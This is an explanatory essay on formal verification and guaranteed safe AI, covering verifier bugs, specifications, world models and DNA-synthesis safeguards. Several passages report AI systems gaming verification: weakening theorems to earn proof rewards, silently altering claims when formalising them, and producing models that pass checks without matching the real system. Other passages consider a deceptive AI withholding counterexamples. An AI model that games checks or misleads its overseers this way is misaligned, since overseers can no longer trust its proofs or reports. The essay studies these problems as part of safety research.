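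Jia and Rinard looked for images that a network misclassified although a verifier had ruled this out. They started from 32 images in each of two standard collections and used five versions of the software that runs the network. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 16 of 160 with handwritten digits and 66 of 160 with small colour photographs. It succeeded in half the cases that used one fast calculation method, which makes larger rounding errors.

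Jia and Rinard deliberately altered the images until the proof had almost no margin, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of the verifier's results were false for ordinary images. Few photographs would have so little margin by chance, but an attacker can alter them in the same way. An error in the seventh decimal place can change a classifier's answer, whereas slightly weak brakes could cause the cart only a gentle bump.

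One sound fix is to include upper limits on rounding error in the proof, as some verifiers already do, though the limits have to match the software that runs the network. Another is to use networks with such coarse numbers that rounding can't affect the result. Jia and Rinard reject a third approach, which is to verify robustness to changes of 0.1 and promise it only for changes of 0.09999, because nobody has established that the rounding errors are smaller than the margin, and somebody who designs the network can magnify them. A bigger margin does help in practice. CROWN, a more cautious verifier, confirmed robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones, but Jia and Rinard still fooled it by building a network for the purpose.

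MIPVerify itself rounds numbers in its calculations, so part of the fault lies in the verifier. Its results were not strict proofs, even for an idealised network that computes without rounding.

### The landing at Warsaw

None of these bugs is known to have hurt anyone. An accident in Poland shows what can happen when a computer's definition of a situation doesn't match reality. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw in heavy rain. Crews landing earlier had reported sudden changes of wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, and a tailwind increased their speed over the ground. The right wheels touched down 770 m along the 2,800 m runway. The aircraft's systems registered the left wheels' touchdown only nine seconds later, 755 m further on.

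The A320's designers made two of its means of braking work only on the ground, since using them in flight could be disastrous. Reverse thrust worked only when the shock absorbers of both main landing gears were compressed. The spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and slow the aircraft, needed either that or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both sides. The pilots could not override these rules. Reverse thrust and the spoilers therefore started only after the left side had settled, and the wheel brakes started about four seconds later. According to *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the remaining runway was by then too short. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two people. The pilots' speed, the water on the runway and worn tyres also contributed.

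The braking logic followed its definition of being on the ground, but that definition rested on the false assumption that an aircraft that has landed will promptly put its weight on both sides. Indirect evidence suggests that nobody had formally verified the logic. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, date the company's use of formal verification in developing flight software to 2001, eight years after the accident. The case therefore isn't a failure of a verified system, but verification might not have prevented it, because proving that reverse thrust never engages in the air would not have changed the landing.

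It would have been more useful to try to prove that reverse thrust is available soon after touchdown, because the proof would have failed in any model that allowed the aircraft to land on one side first. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, written after the accident, Ladkin translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into formal notation, which helped identify ambiguities and omissions.

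### How much of the danger the proofs covered

The bugs in verified systems that fell outside the proofs' assumptions support the objection that formal guarantees inherit the gaps in their specifications and world models, but they don't show that verification failed to make those systems more reliable. Showing that would require a comparison with similar unverified systems.

Compilers provide the best comparison, because Yang and colleagues tested them all in the same way. They found bugs in the *middle end*, the stages that rearrange a program to make it faster, of every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no case of wrong code, after about six years of processor time. CompCert makes fewer optimisations than the big compilers, so its simplicity may explain part of the difference. But if proof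 added nothing to testing, one would expect at least a few middle-end bugs in CompCert.

The evidence on distributed systems is more mixed. Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs reported over one year in four unverified systems. All four had protocol errors, while nobody found any in the verified systems. But only 12 of the 555 bugs, about 2%, were protocol errors. Data storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. Proving the protocols correct would have prevented few of the reported bugs, although a protocol error can be unusually damaging. To prevent most of the reported bugs, engineers would also have to verify the storage and management software.

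Dickson's Mars example raises the same question for a whole mission. His figure of about 20% for software comes from Biswal and Annavarapu (2021). *A Study on Mars Probe Failures* lists 35 probes lost between 1960 and 2020 and attributes six of them, or 17%, to faulty software or programming. Nine of the 35 were smaller craft that never separated from a larger one or perished with it. Without them, the share is six out of 26, or 23%. So 20% is a fair summary of past failures, but not an estimate of the risk to a new mission. Many of the early probes were lost to faulty rockets and engines, while four of the eight main craft in the table launched after 1990 are in the software categories.

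Proofs about onboard software would not have saved all four spacecraft. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because ground software supplied data in English units instead of metric units. For Mars Polar Lander and the European lander Schiaparelli, Biswal and Annavarapu list a hardware component as failing before the software fault.

The proof for the rover Perseverance was also narrower than Dickson suggests. Hupcey and Campbell's *Formal Verification Ensures The Perseverance Rover Lands Safely On Mars* describes how engineers used a tool called PropCheck to check the design of one programmable chip. The chip was part of a navigation system that compared camera images with stored pictures of the terrain to steer the lander to a safe spot. Although Campbell works for the company that sells PropCheck, the two don't claim that anyone verified all the onboard software. The proof therefore addressed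 only part of the risk from computing, and confidence in the rest of the landing depended on other evidence.

### Where the faults lay

The table shows the number of bugs in CompCert and the three distributed systems by location. It omits a handful of crashes in CompCert because Yang and colleagues don't report where the crashes originated.

| Where the fault lay | CompCert | Distributed systems |
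|---|---|---|
| Code outside the proof | 6 | 10 |
| Specification | 0 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 0 | 3 |
| Proved code, in a respect the model omitted | 2 | 1 |
| Proved code, contradicting the theorem | 0 | 0 |

Three of the 24 faults appeared in verified code, but none contradicted what the developers had proved. This is what we would expect if the inheritance objection is correct, and it favours the weak conclusion over the strong one. The proofs moved the gap to their assumptions and, at least for CompCert and the protocols, narrowed it.

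The remaining gap was also easier to search. In the distributed systems, the components responsible for the bugs were typically a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of all the software assumed to be correct in the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at these components that detected 13 of the 16 bugs. They explain that the proved parts did so well because a programming error there survives only if an error in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it.

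The evidence is thin, coming from one compiler and three research prototypes, all built by specialists. A company writing its first specification under time pressure may do worse. One of the main questions in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2023), a survey of verified software in use, is what makes it hard to extend such results to the whole industry. The searches for bugs were also incomplete. Csmith did not generate programs with strings, recursion or fractional numbers, and Fonseca and colleagues did not search for faults in the operating system or the hardware.

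Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list post about Fonseca's study, argues that verified software should be compared with software checked by other methods using the same resources. The comparisons with ordinary compilers and databases don't do this, so they are evidence that proof reduces bugs in the parts it covers, but not that it is the best use of an engineer's time. Whether it is may have changed since these studies, because AI has made proofs much less work to write, though it may also introduce errors into specifications.

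Most of the bug hunters were also not trying to do damage. Random tests and careful reading measure how often assumptions fail by accident, whereas an attacker searches for an assumption that fails and ignores everything the proof covers. Jia and Rinard came closest to searching as an attacker would, and about a quarter of their attempts succeeded. For a guarantee against a hostile or deceptive AI system, their result is probably more relevant than CompCert's six years without an error.

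## Specifications that omit what people meant

Only 2 of the 24 faults in the verified compiler and distributed systems were in specifications. The number is low in good part because these systems are relatively easy to specify. People broadly agree on what a compiler is for, and "the compiled program behaves like the source program" covers most of it. Most of what people want from an AI system is harder to write down.

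Suppose the warehouse's owners change the cart's specification to "the cart never touches a person while moving". An engineer proves that the cart meets it, and every assumption in the world model is true: the floor is dry, the brakes work, and the sensor detects everyone in time. The cart then parks across a fire exit. It meets the specification because it isn't moving and touches nobody, and it would still meet it during a fire. The bridging assumption, that anything that meets the specification is what the owners wanted, is false.

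The obvious repair is to add a rule that the cart never stops within 2 m of a fire exit. But if somebody steps out of the exit in front of the cart, the cart can't obey both rules. The engineer could permit emergency stops and require the cart to move away within 30 seconds. The proof then has to assume that the battery has enough charge and that the person gets out of the way, neither of which mattered before. The designers of the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw faced a similar conflict, since a rule that keeps reverse thrust off in the air can also delay it on the ground.

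In formal methods, a *safety property* is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. A cart that never moves satisfies many such requirements. Dalrymple and colleagues use *safety* more broadly, to mean the most important requirements on a system's behaviour. This broader meaning is closer to what people care about, but it makes the specification harder to write.

### Levels of specification

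Dalrymple and colleagues place specifications on a scale from 0 to 7 by how much safety each kind would provide if implemented successfully. The last column of the table applies each level to the cart.

| Level | Kind of specification | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody writes anything down |
| 1 | Human judges rate the system by intuition | Staff watch the cart and say whether it seems safe |
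| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | "Don't endanger anyone", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | "Never touch a person while moving" |
| 4 | Logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise some human concepts | "Never block an exit", with a network that recognises exits |
| 5 | Many parts that AI writes and people audit | AI drafts rules on exits, ladders and sprinklers, and people check each one |
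| 6 | Handwritten rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | A formal definition of harm to anyone in the building |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, for the cart and everything else |

Engineers routinely write level 3 specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues mention collision avoidance for robots, controllers that keep a drone within a safe region, and software for medical devices. A level 7 specification would cover the fire exit and every similar problem, but nobody knows how to write one.

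The scale ranks specifications by what they would achieve if they were correct, so moving up a level doesn't by itself make a guarantee safer. At level 4, a proof could establish that the cart never parks where the network detects an exit. If a stack of boxes hides the door from the network, the cart may park in front of it even though the proof is valid.

The middle levels get difficult quickly once a system has no clear job. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the person who takes it, so a good formal definition would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. *Harm* is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

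### Proxies under optimisation

Engineers usually get around such difficulties with a *proxy*, something easier to define and measure that normally goes along with what they care about. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a proxy can match people's judgement closely in ordinary conditions but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

A made-up example shows how an accurate rule can fail this way. Suppose the warehouse has 1,000 places where the cart could stop, and 50 of them block an exit. The engineer forbids stopping near an illuminated exit sign, which rules out 48 of the 50. The other two are beside a door whose sign has fallen off. A planner that chose randomly among the 952 permitted places would block an exit about once every 476 stops. But the cart's planner minimises travel time, and places beside doors are quick to reach because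 the aisles lead there. If one of the two bad places is the quickest of the 952, the cart stops there every time.

The planner in this example can choose a bad place simply by being good at finding the best permitted option, because convenient places in the building are more likely to be the ones the rule missed. It needs no goal of defeating the rule and no information about the door. A weak planner might never find the two bad places. Dalrymple and colleagues accordingly conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable, especially for a system that plans or optimises well. Such a system can exploit errors in the world model in much the same way.

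They also require that a specification have a highest possible score, unlike some reward functions, which can increase forever. Once a system has fully satisfied its specification, further optimization can't raise its score. But the warehouse's owners also want speed, so the planner will keep searching for faster options among whatever the rules permit.

Another approach is to learn the specification from data about what people choose or approve of. Dalrymple and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about the usual method, which is to have an algorithm infer a reward function. Many different reward functions generally fit the same data, even an unlimited amount of it, and which one the algorithm infers depends heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect what they want. The learned function is also typically uninterpretable, so it lacks one of the main advantages of a written specification,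 which is that outsiders can read it and object.

### Asking for less than human values

In a reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI, Nora Ammann argues that engineers don't need to specify everything people want. They can specify which states a system must not enter in a particular setting, and separately describe the job it should do. Control engineers call this combination a *reach-avoid problem*. For example, a cart has to reach a loading bay while avoiding certain states on the way.

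This is far less demanding than level 7, and in some industries people already know most of the forbidden states. Power grid operators, for example, have limits for voltage, frequency and the load on each line. In a warehouse, though, the forbidden states are another list that somebody has to complete. They also have to be expressible in the model's variables. A rule can't forbid blocking an exit if the model doesn't represent exits.

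A safer approach than listing forbidden places is to state a condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, the cart might be allowed to stop only inside painted bays, except in an emergency. Somebody who checks that the bays are in sensible places has then dealt with exits, ladders, fuse boxes and anything else outside the bays that would be dangerous to block, without writing rules about any of them. The engineer may still forget a good place for a bay, but that makes the warehouse less convenient, while an omission from a list of forbidden places could get somebody hurt.

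But a sufficient condition can rule out a lot of useful behaviour. Some researchers cited by Dalrymple and colleagues have studied conditions as strict as giving an AI no incentive to influence the outside world, or to find out anything about it. An AI that met both would be hard to use for most jobs, so such a guarantee would be nearly vacuous. Even a strict condition deals only with the kind of harm its author had in mind. For example, painted bays don't prevent the cart's battery from catching fire.

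Specifying the whole system can also be easier than specifying its parts. Nobody has a satisfactory formal definition of which images show a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit anything" is fairly easy to define in terms of positions. Dalrymple and colleagues take this point from earlier work by Seshia and others on verified AI. Specifying the whole system removes a difficulty from the specification, but the proof still depends on how well the car detects pedestrians. If nobody can prove how well the neural network does this, its performance becomes an assumption in the world model. That is probably an improvement, because engineers can measure at what distance a detector works but not whether a definition of *pedestrian* is right.

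Dalrymple et al. and Ammann both propose using AI to look for mistakes in specifications. An AI could search for behaviour that meets a draft specification but would surprise its author, or for cases that two drafts treat differently. A language model asked for awkward ways to satisfy "never touch a person while moving" might well suggest the fire exit example, because its training text mentions fire exits. A search confined to a formal model that contains no fire exits could not find it. People can benefit from what the AI finds without trusting it, since a warehouse manager can see at once that the example is bad. But they would need to trust it before treating a failed search as evidence that the specification is good, because a deceptive AI could withhold its best examples.

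This seems the most promising of these replies for finding omissions nobody has thought of, because the others depend on somebody knowing where to look. It is also a form of testing, applied to the specification instead of the system.

### The dispute over DNA synthesis

The hardest case in this debate concerns machines that build DNA to order. Researchers use them to develop medicines, but they could also be used to make a dangerous virus. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagine an attacker who gets a highly capable AI to design such a virus and the steps for manufacturing it. Their proposal would require proof of safety at every stage. The AI would not produce designs unless they were "provably safe for humans", data centres would not run programs without a safety certificate, and synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. This would rely on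 software that carries a proof of its own compliance and hardware that operates only under a formal contract.

A machine can check a proof quickly, so most of the difficulty lies in stating what the proof has to establish. Andrew Dickson objects that nobody can formally define which genetic sequences are harmful and then derive whether a new one is. A sequence might encode a virus, or somebody might insert it directly into the DNA of a human cell. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell, with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them much more complicated. The simulation would also need detailed starting measurements of a body, and scientists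 at Google needed years to map about a millionth of one human brain.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells, which have to come from observation. They suggest inferring those facts cautiously from data, but don't work out how to do it for this case.

One commenter on Dickson's article replied that Dickson was attacking a much more ambitious proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Their paper mentions "DNA synthesizers that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which requires no simulation, only a list of forbidden sequences and a way to compare each order with it. The specification is at level 3. This is a fair reading of that passage, but a later example in the same paper describes a system that rejects any sequence that could help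 produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, accepts beneficial ones, and verifies that the risk stays below a conservative bound. Its world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease, and Dickson's objection applies to this example almost fully.

A guarantee based on a list would not cover pathogens missing from the list, including any that an AI has newly designed, which was the threat Tegmark and Omohundro started with. It would also need to define how similar a sequence may be to a forbidden one. Changing a single letter would get around a rule that rejects only exact copies, but a rule that rejects anything remotely similar would block a lot of ordinary research. The guarantee would apply only to machines that have the check built in.

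In her reply, Ammann agrees that predicting the course of an illness exactly would be impossible, but says it is unnecessary. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it would be enough to show that it can't get into human cells. Her method pairs each protein encoded by the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and models whether the two could bring about entry through a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nm. If no pair can, the virus is harmless in this respect. If a virus had 30 proteins and human cells displayed 3,000 kinds, the method would have to model 90,000 pairs, which is a lot of work but far less than simulating a body would take.

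This is a sufficient condition, like the painted bays. It blocks some harmless sequences and, as Ammann notes, some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. So she adds a second step. Researchers would develop antibodies against the proteins the test flags, and machines would reject only the fragments for which no antibody can be found. Hospitals would be able to make the antibodies, and a monitoring network would look for the flagged sequences in the environment. She says this is too hard for current capabilities and offers it partly as an illustration.

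Her reply refutes the claim that a useful guarantee requires simulating a whole body, but the better specification has gaps of its own. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model of protein pairs alone could miss the first step of infection. That gap resembles the cart's missing variable for its load, and a virologist would spot it quickly. Other gaps come from choosing cell entry as the thing to prevent. A toxin can do damage from outside a cell, many bacteria multiply outside cells, people can insert DNA into a cell artificially, and a crop disease can cause a famine without infecting anyone. A regulator could add a condition for each of these, but would still have to look for other omissions.

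### Harm to other people's software

A similar argument applies even to computers, which are less messy than biology and whose behaviour people can in principle describe down to the last bit. Another commenter on Dickson's article thought it realistic to prove properties of a program itself, such as that it has no buffer overflows, never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, or even meets a full description of its intended behaviour. But the commenter asked how anyone would prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends could be ordinary, and only the sequence would trigger the bug. A proof would need a description of that server, including the bug, and of every other system the program might reach.

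A program that can't communicate with anything satisfies the requirement but is rarely very useful. Whether a less isolated program satisfies it depends on facts about other people's software that its author doesn't have.

Omohundro's contributions to the same discussion suggest a way around this by verifying the potential victim. Proving that a server is secure against every program requires a description of only that server, because the proof can treat any outside input as arbitrary, whereas proving a program harmless to every server requires describing them all. The theorems that Anthropic published about open-source libraries have this form, since they hold for any input under 64 MB, regardless of who sends it or why. Omohundro says that the goal is infrastructure that AI can't attack successfully, and expects a difficult period while older systems remain vulnerable.

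This looks like the better plan for software because it replaces a specification nobody could write with one people already write. It works less well for DNA because nobody can redesign the human body to be verifiable. The antibodies in Ammann's proposal are probably the nearest equivalent, since they protect the potential victim instead of trying to recognise every dangerous sequence in advance.

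### Cheap proofs and AI-written specifications

Until recently, the proof alone cost too much for most projects, so it made little practical difference whether the specification or the proof was harder. AI has changed this. According to OpenNET, the proofs about open-source libraries total about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction, which no company would have paid people to write.

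The specifications took very little work to produce, because software generated them from the fuzz tests. They also require little, since a program that ignores its input and exits immediately would satisfy "exits normally without a crash". In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds separates properties, which should always or never be true, from a specification, which describes what a system does. Not crashing is a property in this sense. It is valuable for security, but a library that never crashes may still not do its job. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression method zlib conforms to a published standard, a much fuller requirement that engineers had agreed on long before.

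Many systems have no specification to verify them against. In *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds of the formal-methods company Galois imagines aliens who threaten to destroy humanity unless it verifies the compiler GCC within a year. Dodds thinks people could do it if money were no object, since others have already verified a smaller compiler. He suggests that once a good specification exists, verification is "not difficult, merely expensive". If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody would know what to prove.

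According to Dodds, useful specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about. They also tend to describe a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, have the agreement of the people involved, and stay much the same as the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and operating-system kernels fit this description and are the main successes of formal verification, but Dodds considers them a tiny and unrepresentative niche. "Do no harm" has almost none of these properties. If Dodds is right, AI is making verification easier for problems that people already knew how to specify, while the rest remain difficult.

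AI infrastructure includes a good deal of the kind of software Dodds considers suitable, and Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) presents research into whether formal methods could meaningfully secure it. This is a narrower aim than proving that an AI's actions are harmless. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme also moved towards cybersecurity in 2026. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the programme's call for proposals assumes that people can benefit from AI's speed without having to trust it. That is true of proofs, which a simple program can check, unless the AI also writes the theorem and nobody reads it.

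Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, collect evidence of what can go wrong with specifications. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have an interest in concluding that experts are still necessary, but their examples are easy to check. In one, from the benchmark FaithformBench, an AI system had to translate into formal language the incorrect claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system translated the claim faithfully except that it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and a prover can derive anything from an impossible premise, so the formal version of the false claim was a true theorem.

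FaithformBench found such silent corrections in every specially trained translation system it tested. The problem was worst in the systems that were best at translating correct statements, so choosing a system by its score on ordinary examples risks favoring one that makes silent corrections.

Tolmach and Klaus also report that when one AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into formal statements, the proof checker could read 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Another study found that some AI-written program specifications left out assumptions about the input, some accepted wrong outputs, and some rejected correct ones. Other language models judging these specifications missed a quarter of the failures.

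AI can also misdescribe the system it is supposed to verify. The benchmark paper SysMoBench reports that Claude, when asked for a formal model of how the database Etcd keeps its copies consistent, returned roughly the model in the appendix of the paper that introduced Raft, the underlying protocol. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the real program.

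These figures come from different tasks and models, and some may already be out of date because AI is improving quickly. The incentive behind some of the failures may last longer. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI rewarded whenever a proof succeeds can often earn the reward by weakening the theorem. Better provers will also be better at finding a statement that is just weak enough to prove, which is Goodhart's law applied to the specification.

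Proofs that take little effort to produce can help catch this. A prover can test whether a theorem's premises are impossible by trying to derive a contradiction from them, which would have immediately exposed the theorem about 3^x = 5. Engineers can test whether a specification constrains the program at all by breaking the program on purpose and checking whether the proof still succeeds, as Fonseca and colleagues did by hand with IronFleet. An AI could do this thousands of times, and could also try to prove surprising consequences of a specification for people to review. So stating the right theorem should get somewhat easier too.

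But these checks mostly find empty specifications, and a specification can demand a lot while still omitting something important. "Never touch a person while moving" would pass both tests, because its premises can be met and a cart with broken brakes violates it. Somebody who knows the building still has to read it and notice that it leaves out the fire exit. People need to read the specifications even when they don't need to read 180 million lines of proof, and Tolmach and Klaus note that experts worked for years on the specification of the seL4 kernel, which has 8,700 lines.

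## World models that deliberately allow more than can happen

Even with the right specification, a guarantee fails if the world model rules out something that then happens. Critics often say this is inevitable, because nobody can describe a warehouse exactly, let alone a power grid or a person. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI reply that the description doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows everything that can happen.

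Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. The model can be correct without specifying the exact temperature, and the limit is enough to prove that a part that melts at 60 degrees won't melt.

### What makes a model sound

A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and usually more. If an engineer proves that nothing the model allows leads to a collision, then the real system can't have a collision either. But if the model does allow a collision, that collision may be impossible in the real system, so the engineer knows only that the proof has failed.

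A model is therefore less useful if it allows too much and dangerous if it allows too little. Scientists usually try to make both errors small, which produces a different kind of model. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers represented with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has proved a limit on how far the springs can differ from real rubber, so the simulation is accurate but not sound.

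Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal condition for soundness in a footnote. Let X be the set of real states of the world, and let f give the probability distribution over the next real state. Let A be the set of abstract states that appear in the model, and let g give the distribution over the next abstract state. A relation a links each real state to the abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

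f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

Each composition is read from left to right. On the left side of ⪯, the world takes a step and we then describe the result in the model's terms. On the right side, we describe the current state in the model's terms and the model then takes a step. Ignoring probabilities, ⪯ means that every result on the left is also a result on the right.

For example, suppose a model of the warehouse cart has only two speeds, "slow" for up to 1 m/s and "fast" for 1 to 2 m/s. A real cart moving at 1.2 m/s brakes for a tenth of a second. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it slows to 0.8 m/s, which is slow. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², it slows to 1.05 m/s, which is still fast. A sound model must therefore allow a fast cart to be either slow or fast after this step. Such a model also allows a cart at 1.9 m/s to become slow within a tenth of a second, which would take a deceleration of 9 m/s² and can't happen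 with these brakes. An overapproximation includes impossible steps like this one, which do no harm except that they may make some true statements impossible to prove.

If the condition holds for one step from every state, it holds for any number of steps, so checking single steps is enough. But the condition refers to f, the true behaviour of the world, which nobody has written down.

### Leaving things open without probabilities

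A modeller can express uncertainty through *nondeterminism*, which leaves a quantity or behaviour open within a set instead of assigning probabilities. The proof must then hold for every member of the set. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that this is different from randomness. To model people, they suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, some of which may be random, and having a verifier check the specification for every one.

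The difference matters most when something in the system makes choices. Suppose a warehouse has two aisles, and the cart lands on oil in one stop out of 10,000 in the north aisle and one out of 500 in the south aisle. Last year, 90% of its stops were in the north aisle, so the average probability of oil was 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00029, or about 1 in 3,400. If a new planner always uses the south aisle because it is shorter, the probability rises to 1 in 500, almost seven times as high. A model that leaves the choice of aisle open gives a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The proof has to hold at 1 in 500, so it covers every planner, including one that always picks the aisle with more oil.

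This range represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the stops between the aisles. Reasoning with such sets is called *imprecise probability*. Modellers can use probabilities where they have evidence, such as records of spills, and leave everything else open. A range from 0 to 1 would express complete ignorance. The world model in the 2024 definition has this form, since it returns a set of distributions for each action.

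Britain's Safeguarded AI programme recruited specialists in imprecise probability, among other fields, to develop a language for world models that deliberately allow more than can happen. People, and later AI systems, would use the language to write world models for many domains and check proofs about them.

### The price of a wider model

Suppose the engineer had assumed a deceleration of only 1.5 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². The stopping distance would grow from 0.7 m to 1.53 m, and the proof would cover both dry and oily floors without any reference to oil. It would also cover any other cause of weak braking, known or not, as long as the cart can still decelerate at 1.5 m/s² or more.

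Lowering the assumed braking deceleration further, to 0.2 m/s², would cover almost any floor, since it requires a friction coefficient of just 0.02, roughly that of a skate on ice. But the stopping distance would then be 0.2 + 2²/(2 × 0.2) = 10.2 m. In an 8 m aisle, the shelf at the far end is always closer than that, so a cart that has to brake for anything within 10.2 m never starts, which makes the guarantee true but vacuous.

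The engineer could also keep the existing sensor, which detects obstacles at 0.7 m, and lower the speed limit instead:

| Assumed minimum deceleration | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Highest safe speed with the 0.7 m sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.7 m | 2 m/s |
| 1.5 m/s² | 1.53 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 4.2 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 0.2 m/s² | 10.2 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0 | No limit | 0 |

The last row allows for brakes that don't work at all. It covers every floor, but under that assumption only a parked cart can be proved safe. Between the extremes, a guarantee's usefulness depends on the job. A speed of 0.5 m/s may be fine for delivering post in an office but far too slow for a busy warehouse.

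Allowances that are workable separately can also stop a system from operating when they are combined. On a dry floor the cart takes 0.6 s to stop, so allowing for a person who runs towards it at 6 m/s adds 3.6 m to the clearance it needs, for a total of 4.3 m. On the oily floor it takes 1.43 s, and the same runner brings the total to 10.1 m. The cart can still move in part of the 8 m aisle if the model allows for only the runner or only the oil, but it can't start if the model allows for both.

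A plain set of possibilities can't show that an event is possible but rare, such as somebody sprinting towards a cart that has just reached an oil spill. This is a good practical reason to put some probabilities back into the model. If records support a limit on how often the cart stops on oil, the engineer can prove safety for dry floors and add that limit to the probability of failure.

### Omitted causes and omitted effects

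The oil was easy to include because braking strength was already in the model. The modeller can include pedestrians by letting each obstacle move in any direction at up to 1 m/s. This doesn't require a theory of why people walk where they do, so the proof also covers somebody who is drunk or looking at a phone. It doesn't cover anybody who runs, unless the modeller thinks of running and raises the limit.

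If the set also includes a person stepping out from behind a nearby shelf, the proof fails for a cart moving at 2 m/s. The failure reflects a real danger rather than an overly cautious model, so the warehouse needs a lower speed limit near the ends of shelves.

Widening the sets doesn't account for the loose box that slid off the cart, because no range of speeds, distances or decelerations includes a box. The model can meet the formal condition for soundness even when the box hits somebody. The relation a describes each real state only by the positions of the cart and the obstacle and the cart's speed, so the moment of the injury is described as "cart stopped, no contact", which the model allows. The specification can't cover the box either, because it is limited to what the model describes.

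A heavy load might also weaken the braking, but the model's lower limit of 1.5 m/s² allows for that without a variable for load. So a set of possibilities covers omitted *causes* of what is in the model, but not omitted *effects*. Reviewers of such a model should therefore shift time from looking for other causes of weak braking to looking for other effects of braking.

### Testing soundness against recordings

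The claim that the floor always allows 1.5 m/s² is a bridging assumption. It is easier to believe than an exact figure, but a proof about the cart can't establish it. Engineers can test such claims systematically using *reachable sets*. A model's reachable set at a given moment contains every value that a measured quantity could have then. A model is *reachset-conformant* if its reachable set contains that of the real system at every moment, for every way of operating the system.

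Althoff and Dolan introduced reachset conformance in 2012, and Roehm and others formalised it in 2016, according to Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) explains that safety properties carry over from the model to the system exactly when the model is reachset-conformant. Nobody can observe the full reachable set of a real machine, so engineers check whether recorded measurements fall within the model's set.

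Suppose the cart brakes from 2 m/s, and the model allows any deceleration of at least 1.5 m/s². Half a second after the brakes engage, the cart's speed should be at most 1.25 m/s. A recorded speed of 1.1 m/s is consistent with the model, while 1.4 m/s would show that the model is wrong.

This relation doesn't guarantee that every conclusion proved about the model holds for the system. Imagine a quantity that is either +1 at two successive moments or −1 at both. A model in which it always changes sign has the same reachable set, +1 and −1, at each moment. The model therefore passes the test, but it could be used to prove the false conclusion that the quantity always changes. To rule this out, the model has to reproduce each recording as a whole. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) calls this trace conformance,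 and also considers a still stricter relation that requires the model to match the system's internal states. The condition in the 2024 paper is closer to these. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) uses the weaker reachset conformance because the stricter relations are harder to achieve for robots with arbitrary disturbances and noisy sensors.

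Recordings can also help build the model. The engineer starts with an ordinary model that makes exact predictions, adds uncertain terms to its equations, and has a computer find the smallest ranges for these terms that make the model cover every recording. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues did this with a car brake on a test bench, recording eight stops from the equivalent of 100 km/h with the brake cold or hot, dry, wet or corroded. When they fitted one exact model to six of the recordings, its average squared error in predicting brake pressure was roughly ten times that of models fitted to each recording separately. With uncertain terms added, one model covered all six recordings and the two they had held back.

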